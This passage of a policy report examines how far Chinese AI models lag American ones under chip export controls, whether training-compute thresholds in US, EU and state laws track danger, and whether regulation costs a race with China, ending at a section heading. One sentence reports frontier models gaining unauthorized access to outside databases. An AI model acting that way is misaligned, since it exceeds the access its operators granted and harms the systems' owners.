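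The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek reported that its V4 model matched American models that were about two months old, while CAISI judged it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference arose on tests that DeepSeek had not featured. V4 solved 97% of the problems in a competition-mathematics test, more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But in an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, deliberately or not, so estimates based only on public benchmarks probably understate how far behind a trailing developer is. CAISI is a government body that evaluates foreign competitors, so it could have an interest in finding a large gap, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

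CAISI combines the tests with a method from educational testing. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI's method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 had 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time. At the current pace of AI, eight months is long enough for a big difference in ability to develop.

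Stanford's 2.7% gap looks like a near tie mainly because it is a percentage of a rating. The ratings, which are similar to those of chess players, come from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Leading models are rated around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini by the same 56%, as Epoch AI noted, but OpenAI's mini models are clearly worse on some other tests.

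The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka counts the days since the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. Averages over a long period smooth this out, but they react slowly to real changes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set of tests is poorly suited to comparing several generations of models. They note that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow.

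These measures cover only released models, but all of them put the best Chinese models months rather than years behind.

### The DeepSeek case

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Many people took it as proof that the controls had failed, largely because DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure in its V3 technical report by multiplying 2.8 million hours of H800 use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Within days of R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one trading day, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

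DeepSeek's report stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, the purchase of the chips and the additional training that turned V3 into R1. The omissions are large because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. The figure was correct for what it measured, but commentators compared it with American companies' total budgets.

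Training compute allows a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and guesses, with much less confidence, that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as much. Ordinary progress explains part of the difference. V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o, on which o1 was probably based, and the estimates of algorithmic progress in the previous section suggest that better methods alone would have cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four in that time. The rest of the difference came from DeepSeek's engineering, from knowing that reasoning models worked, and perhaps from error in the guess about o1.

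R1 is also a poor test of what China can do without advanced chips, because DeepSeek used H800s, advanced chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1's success is better evidence that the first version of the export rules had a gap.

In Epoch AI's data, the leading Chinese open-weight models of late 2025 still used only $4 \times 10^{24}$ to $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute, about the same as R1, while GPT-5 used perhaps 15 times as much. Yet the Chinese models kept improving. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reached a score on Epoch AI's combined index that OpenAI's o3 had exceeded in April. More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. The American company xAI used an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Grok 4, over seven times as much as GPT-5 used, and Grok 4 scored lower.

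### Three ways to catch up with less compute

Epoch AI examined how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. Such a developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or learn from their models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders.

Invention probably doesn't make up for China's shortage of advanced chips. The shortage does encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek has developed several techniques that save memory or computing. A small developer can also try risky ideas more easily, because a failed run costs it less money. But testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ones help mainly in large training runs. The richer companies also pay junior scientists around twice as much as DeepSeek does. Most of the major advances behind today's language models, including the transformer and reasoning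 models, came from Google and OpenAI.

Copying an advance in AI is faster than making one. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had nearly reproduced it from limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But a company that learned every detail of a new model on its release day would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leaders would advance further in that time. American companies can also copy Chinese ones, since they can read the papers and download the weights that DeepSeek publishes.

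Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, favors the follower most clearly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens this way, and DeepSeek's R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion. DeepSeek itself trained smaller models on R1's outputs, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
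|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on some mathematics tests, but the saving on the science test was only several-fold. Epoch AI's rough guess for a broad range of abilities is also several-fold. Distilled models tend to be weaker outside the tests they were tuned for, and a developer that wants good reasoning still needs to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Nor can a company take the lead through distillation, because it needs someone else's stronger model to learn from, and the leaders can withhold their best models from the public.

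### The arithmetic of a tenfold deficit

A large deficit in compute can go together with a short lag because the frontier moves so fast. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Developers have increased training compute four- to fivefold a year, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability about 2.8-fold a year on Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of roughly 12-fold a year. If the follower has $1/R$ of the leader's effective compute and the leader's grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the lag in months is

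$$\text{lag} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

With $R = 10$ and $g = 12$, the lag is about 11 months. The follower now has the effective compute the leader had 11 months ago, which is a tenth of what the leader has today.

| Deficit | Frontier grows 4-fold a year | 12-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 25-fold | 28 months | 16 months | 10 months |

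The last column uses Epoch AI's later best guess that better methods multiply effective compute by ten each year. The lags in the table of measurements are consistent with either a tenfold deficit and fast progress or a deficit that distillation has reduced to about threefold, so we can't tell from them which is right. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which is what the formula gives if effective compute grows about 3- to 10-fold a year.

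A short lag is therefore not evidence that the controls have failed. If China had a tenth of America's compute, its models would be less than a year behind, even if it copied none of the leading labs' secrets. Anyone who expected the controls to hold Chinese models back by several years was assuming that China would have a hundredth of America's compute or less.

The formula assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If American developers instead increase their training compute fivefold a year while Chinese developers only double theirs, the compute gap grows 2.5-fold each year, which adds over four months to the lag annually. RAND expected in 2025 that the controls might have a greater effect as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei chips, plus the extra electricity and networking they require.

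China is already much further behind the United States in computing capacity than in the ability of its models. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and the United States has received about seven times as much as China since 2022. At that growth rate, a sevenfold gap amounts to a lag of about two years. Chinese companies can build a model almost as good as the American ones and still be unable to run it for nearly as many users or AI agents.

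### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the chip controls can quote Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. Chinese developers have some reason to complain, since they want to buy more chips, but production figures support them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. It concluded that selling H200s to China would give away an advantage that China cannot soon overcome on its own.

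Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build the industry that Washington wanted to hold back. TrendForce expects Chinese products to take nearly 90% of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, the Chinese government has pushed data centers to use domestic chips, which has brought local makers more customers. Those sales help fund better chips, while Nvidia loses revenue and the loyalty of Chinese programmers. Chinese developers may also have learned to be efficient because chips were scarce. On this view, the controls gave the United States a lead of some months but will leave it with a stronger competitor in the 2030s.

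The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because most foreign chips are missing from the market it measures. Tom's Hardware still puts Chinese data-center chips five to ten years behind Nvidia's. It is also unclear how much of China's effort is due to the controls. Beijing had subsidized chipmaking for years before 2022, and it restricted imports of the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow them. This weakens both the argument that more sales would have kept China dependent and the argument that American rules alone explain the present shortage. The longer-term risk is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but it is much less certain about the period after that because China may catch up in chipmaking.

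The evidence supports the claim that China cannot keep up without advanced chips if "keeping up" means matching the best American models or running AI on the same scale. It does not support the stronger claim, which many people used to defend the controls, that a chip shortage would leave Chinese models far behind. On the evidence so far, a better slogan would be "fewer chips keep China's models months behind and its computing capacity years behind". The rule on remote access may be a harder test, because it restricts a source of compute that the earlier rules left open.

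## The claim that more training compute means a more dangerous model

Governments use compute in export controls to hold back a rival, and in domestic AI laws to decide which models to watch. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, California and New York have all adopted rules that place extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of FLOP. The reasoning is that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm.

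### How a correlation became law

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for training a model. Anyone training a model above it had to tell the federal government about the training run, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. No known model had used that much compute at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) observes that the order named specific harms, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but based its threshold on compute, an input to training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

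The EU chose a lower threshold, about half the compute that outside researchers think GPT-4's training took. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model above $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Lawmakers meant this as a starting point, and *Recital 111* provides for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks of what models can do.

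SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would also have covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold but imposes much lighter duties. The California Legislature acknowledged his concern in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which state that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

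New York's RAISE Act originally differed from SB 53 in several ways, but lawmakers rewrote it in March 2026 and took most of the new definitions from California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for biological sequence models | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
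| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | A transparency report for each new model and incident reports within 15 days; above $500 million in revenue, also a public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 1, 2026 |
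| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Much the same as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The penalties vary widely. The EU can fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the European Commission describes technical dialogues with companies as the "first tool of choice". California's fines stop at $1 million per violation and New York's at $3 million. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law and is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

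None of these laws forbids training a model above the compute threshold. Developers who cross it face expenses and paperwork even if their model is harmless, and a dangerous model below it may get no official attention.

### The case for a threshold

The researchers who argued for compute thresholds made a narrower claim than the slogan. Sastry and colleagues stressed in 2024 that compute is easier to measure and check than data or algorithms. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler compared training compute with other ways of choosing which models to regulate and concluded that it was the best available "initial filter".

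Their main reason was that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but can test the model's abilities only once it exists. The number of users becomes clear even later. Compute also leaves traces that outsiders can check, such as a cloud provider's records, and it roughly tracks general ability, as the scaling law would suggest. Heim and Koessler wanted a threshold to trigger a closer look, such as an evaluation, and the results of that, not the threshold itself, to determine which safety measures a model needs.

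Compute thresholds also have the advantage of covering few companies, because compute is expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a threshold exempts everyone else. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that reaching the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

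### Placing a model against the lines

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate its training compute. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute $C$ is therefore approximately

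$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This is almost four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American ones. The EU therefore treats the model as a systemic risk unless Meta can show otherwise, while California's SB 53 does not cover it.

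DeepSeek's V3 came out five months later. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the smaller number is the right one for the formula. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. (Using all the parameters would give $6 \times 10^{25}$ and wrongly put the model above the threshold.) Yet in DeepSeek's own comparison, V3 scored 59% on the graduate-level science test GPQA, against 51% for Llama 3.1, which is above the threshold. DeepSeek's later R1 scored 71.5% and was also below the threshold.

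The formula covers only the main training run. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU counts the generation of synthetic data as well. Outsiders can seldom estimate how much compute these steps use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that governments rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

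### A fixed line in a moving field

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 outperformed it with only 8 billion parameters. By the $6ND$ formula, training the newer model took about a fifth as much compute.

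If the compute needed for a given ability falls 2.8-fold a year, as earlier estimates of algorithmic progress suggest, an ability that took $10^{26}$ FLOP in October 2023 would take about $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. If it falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's later best guess, the same ability would take $10^{23}$.

The compute used to train frontier models keeps growing, so more models pass any fixed threshold. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by June 2025. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above $10^{26}$. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months.

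These two trends call for opposite changes to a compute threshold. A government that wants to watch the most advanced models has to raise it as the frontier moves, while one that wants to watch every model able to help someone make a weapon has to lower it, because such models take less compute to train over time. The AI Act lists both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to update its threshold, but doesn't specify whether each should raise or lower it. The Commission says it aims to single out "the most advanced models", which implies raising the threshold. A model that exceeded it in 2024 would then escape scrutiny despite being no safer.

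Experts also disagree about where the danger starts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. The thresholds above which they would ban training altogether range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. Some of this thousandfold difference comes from differing levels of caution, but it would hardly be so large if anyone knew how much compute makes a model dangerous.

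### More ability without more training compute

In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a better model than GPT-4.5, which had come out five months earlier. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute, probably because OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Epoch AI's estimates imply roughly 6 to 7 times $10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-5. If that is right, a new model trained with the same compute and released today would need no transparency report under SB 53, although it would be well above the EU's threshold.

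Reasoning models weaken the connection further, since they perform better when they have more compute for each answer. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the ARC-AGI reasoning test in December 2024, and 88% when it could use about 172 times as much compute to answer, though its training compute was the same both times. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's training compute how capable it will be when a customer with a large budget uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. The paper still describes training thresholds as useful for a first screening.

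Distillation makes a model more capable with very little additional training compute. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter distilled model from an existing model by the Chinese company Alibaba, which had taken about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Training it on 4 billion tokens of R1's output would add only about 0.02% to that total, yet the result came close to R1 in competition mathematics. No one could tell from the FLOP count that the model had learned from a much stronger one.

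In biology, the danger may come from relatively small, specialized models. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The formula gives $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, over 20 times the biological threshold in Biden's order but far below the thresholds now in force. Its predecessor, Evo, used only around $10^{22}$. In 2025 researchers used models from this family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't harm people, and Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. SB 53 would not require a less careful developer to do the same. The law covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a DNA model might be exempt at any size.

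Gupta and Reddie give military examples. Ukraine's army uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models have, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Someone in China has compiled a set of images for training a model to recognize radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a model needs little compute, and its military value depends on the images.

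This is good evidence against what Gupta and Reddie call the "LLM mirage", the belief that a model trained with little compute must be fairly safe. It is weaker evidence against the thresholds, because lawmakers wrote them for general-purpose models, not targeting systems. Gupta and Reddie also say that they don't consider compute irrelevant. Their more damaging criticism is that the American government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so nobody could test whether a threshold was in the right place, and officials could drop or move it for commercial reasons. When the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, but did not discuss which misuse the rule was meant to stop.

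### How lawmakers have adjusted

The most common adjustment is to add a second test. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's original law instead set a $100 million threshold for spending on compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that that test would have covered a different and potentially broader set of companies.

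A revenue test shows which companies can afford compliance, but it has little to do with how dangerous their models are. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet could train one of the largest models and owe California only the basic duties. Because the revenue test applies on top of the compute test, it makes the law less burdensome but can't catch any risky model that the compute test misses.

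New York's legislature tried to address one of the gaps in 2025. The RAISE Act it passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the National Law Review. The March 2026 rewrite removed this provision. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The provision would have achieved little anyway, because distilling 4 billion tokens into a 32-billion-parameter model costs around $1,300 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its chips.

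The EU's approach is closer to what Heim and Koessler had in mind. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the Commission can designate other models as systemic risks, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025). The rules therefore allow errors in both directions to be corrected, but the Commission has been slow in practice. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, but LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that it put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, which it would need to identify dangerous models below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that it had not committed to changing the number, although experts and EU governments had urged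 it to.

California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and can recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. Only the legislature can make them. The annual review responds to a complaint about SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that critics had expected the bill to go out of date because its threshold could not incorporate other measures as the technology developed.

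Hooker and the forecast by Kumar and Manning both suggest a compute threshold that moves automatically. If the threshold covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. With Grok 4 as the largest run, it would have included GPT-5. Such a rule would suit a government that wants to keep up with the most advanced models. But it would gradually release older models from oversight, and a developer could not be sure where the threshold would be when it finished its model.

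Washington is again disputing where to set the compute threshold. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic would treat models above $10^{25}$ FLOP as frontier models. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about cost, since on DeepSeek's figures for V3, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost about $17 million, which many start-ups can raise. But his objection is about who should bear the bill's burden, and DeepSeek's models show that a run costing even less can produce a very capable model.

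### Testing what models can do

Gupta and Reddie would rather regulate what models can do. They propose that independent evaluators continually test combinations of data, algorithms and hardware on dangerous tasks, such as designing a new toxic molecule or writing a working exploit for a software flaw. If a cluster of mid-range chips were enough for one of these tasks, the government would lower its compute thresholds to match. The tests would have to measure skill as well as knowledge. The WMDP benchmark mostly tests whether a model can answer questions about hazardous subjects, which is easier than planning every step of a synthesis.

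This would measure danger much more directly, but it can't fully replace a threshold. Evaluators can test a model only after training, and there are far too many models to test them all, so they need a quick way to decide which to test first. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could optimize their models for the tests and that companies with better access to the evaluators would have an advantage. Official standards are also scarce. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (updated in 2026).

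SB 53 already combines the two methods to some extent. Compute and revenue determine which companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, but each company chooses its own tests and limits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes it mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Its list of questions that California still has to settle includes which companies to cover.

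### What the threshold is still good for

The claim that more training compute means a more dangerous model has been a reasonable guide for comparing general-purpose models trained at about the same time with similar methods. It fails when the models were trained a year or more apart, when one learned from a stronger model or uses far more compute for each answer, or when one is specialized. The stronger claim, that models below a fixed compute threshold are safe enough to ignore, was already doubtful in 2023, when Biden's executive order set a separate, lower threshold for biology models.

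Recent experience supports using compute as a first filter. *Trust but Verify* notes that frontier models have now exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, risks that were hypothetical a few years ago. Such abilities tend to appear first in the leading companies' models and usually reach cheaper models some months later. A government that closely examines the largest training runs can use those months to prepare for models below its compute threshold to gain the same abilities.

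## The claim that regulation means losing a race with China

Opponents of laws such as SB 53 often argue that any burden on American AI developers helps China. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws relies on this argument. The slogan combines three claims: that China is racing the United States to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), that regulation slows a country enough to change which one leads, and that whichever country builds AGI first keeps its lead.

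### What Beijing's plans call for

American worries about an AI race date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan's goal was for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. China could pursue that goal without trying to build AGI.

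Later plans are even more practical. The AI+ Initiative of 2025 is China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, and according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to spread a technology through the economy. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI also sounds less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

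Matt Sheehan, now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They saw no sign of a huge state project to build it. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies.

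A government can keep its aims out of its published plans, so its actions are better evidence. To make a serious national attempt at AGI, China would have to pool its scarce chips, and Transformer found no concerted move to do that. Chan told a House committee that China does have a program similar to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make chips at home (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

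### What the companies want

Several of China's leading AI companies do say that they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors so in a closed meeting in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). An institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript was genuine, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI and regards its products as by-products. He expects today's AI agents to be followed by models that keep learning, which could then develop their own successors.

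Chan mentions Alibaba as another company that talks about AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea".

These companies have far less money than their American competitors. In the table, the Alibaba and Microsoft figures come from Chan, the Zhipu and OpenAI figures from Transformer, and the DeepSeek figure from 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. The Anthropic figure is the Epoch AI estimate from the section on compute.

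| Chinese company | Its money | An American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over $53 billion for AI over three years | Microsoft: about $80 billion of AI investment in 2025 alone |
| Zhipu | About $2 billion raised, including its stock market listing | OpenAI: $13 billion from Microsoft alone |
| DeepSeek | Over 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round, in June 2026 | Anthropic: almost $10 billion for compute from July to September 2026 |

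Low spending by Chinese companies is weak evidence of low ambition, although people who doubt that China is racing often cite such figures. American chip controls and scarcer capital would limit a Chinese company's budget whatever its aims were.

Some analysts therefore see more of a contest than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson, for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), that he is an outlier in thinking Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. Thompson consulted a dozen specialists and found that confidence in the prevailing view was weakening. The state also plays a small part through China's national AI industry fund, which joined DeepSeek's funding round along with Tencent and other companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, put in the most, about 20 billion yuan.

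This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the government mainly wants to put AI to use. The two countries still compete in other ways. Chan lists cheaper and more efficient models, wider adoption, and AI in robots and other machines, and adds that China's military has long wanted AI too. Those contests matter, but a country would not lose them because one frontier model came out a few months late.

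### China's own rules

China had binding rules on AI before the United States or the European Union did. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to register them with the internet regulator. Rules on synthetic images, audio and video followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI that August. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

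Much of China's AI regulation serves censorship more than safety, and the generative AI rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. But the rules can delay a release. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, and most people could not use it until the end of August, after the regulator approved a first group of chatbots. Some of that time may have gone into improving the product. The wait didn't prevent Baidu or its competitors from training better models.

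China still has no single national AI law, as 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports, although officials have worked on one since 2023. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up the work, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and it repeated the promise on November 3. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026) reports that the agency wants safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system and expects developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency also plans to make compliance easier with transition periods and "sandboxes", which let companies experiment more freely under supervision. Since the law has already been in drafting for three years, another promise is weak evidence that it is near.

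Chinese commentators also worry about strict rules. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, 钟 (2026) criticized the EU for regulation that hinders innovation and the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

### What rules have cost

Technology regulation can drive products off the market or delay them. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and new ones arrived at half the previous rate, according to research by the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues. Privacy rules also delayed Google's chatbot Bard, which launched in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised concerns. That delay affected European users but didn't stop Google from developing the chatbot.

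The AI Act's burden is harder to measure because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The Act applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties there. It could leave Europeans without access to some models, but it can hardly explain a difference between the United States and China.

Capital and market size explain much of what people attribute to regulation. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Britain had left the EU and had no general AI law, yet it attracted less than a twentieth of the American total. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and its venture capital funds and technology companies are much richer.

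China's shortage of compute is enough to account for its lag. Liang told the investors that the gap with the United States came mainly from a difference in resources. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, was working with a twentieth of the Americans' compute, and was 12 to 18 months behind. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the formula from the section on chips predicts a lag of about 14 months for a twentyfold deficit. That leaves little of the lag to attribute to China's filing rules, though Liang was raising money and had a reason to stress what money could buy.

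### How large a delay would have to be

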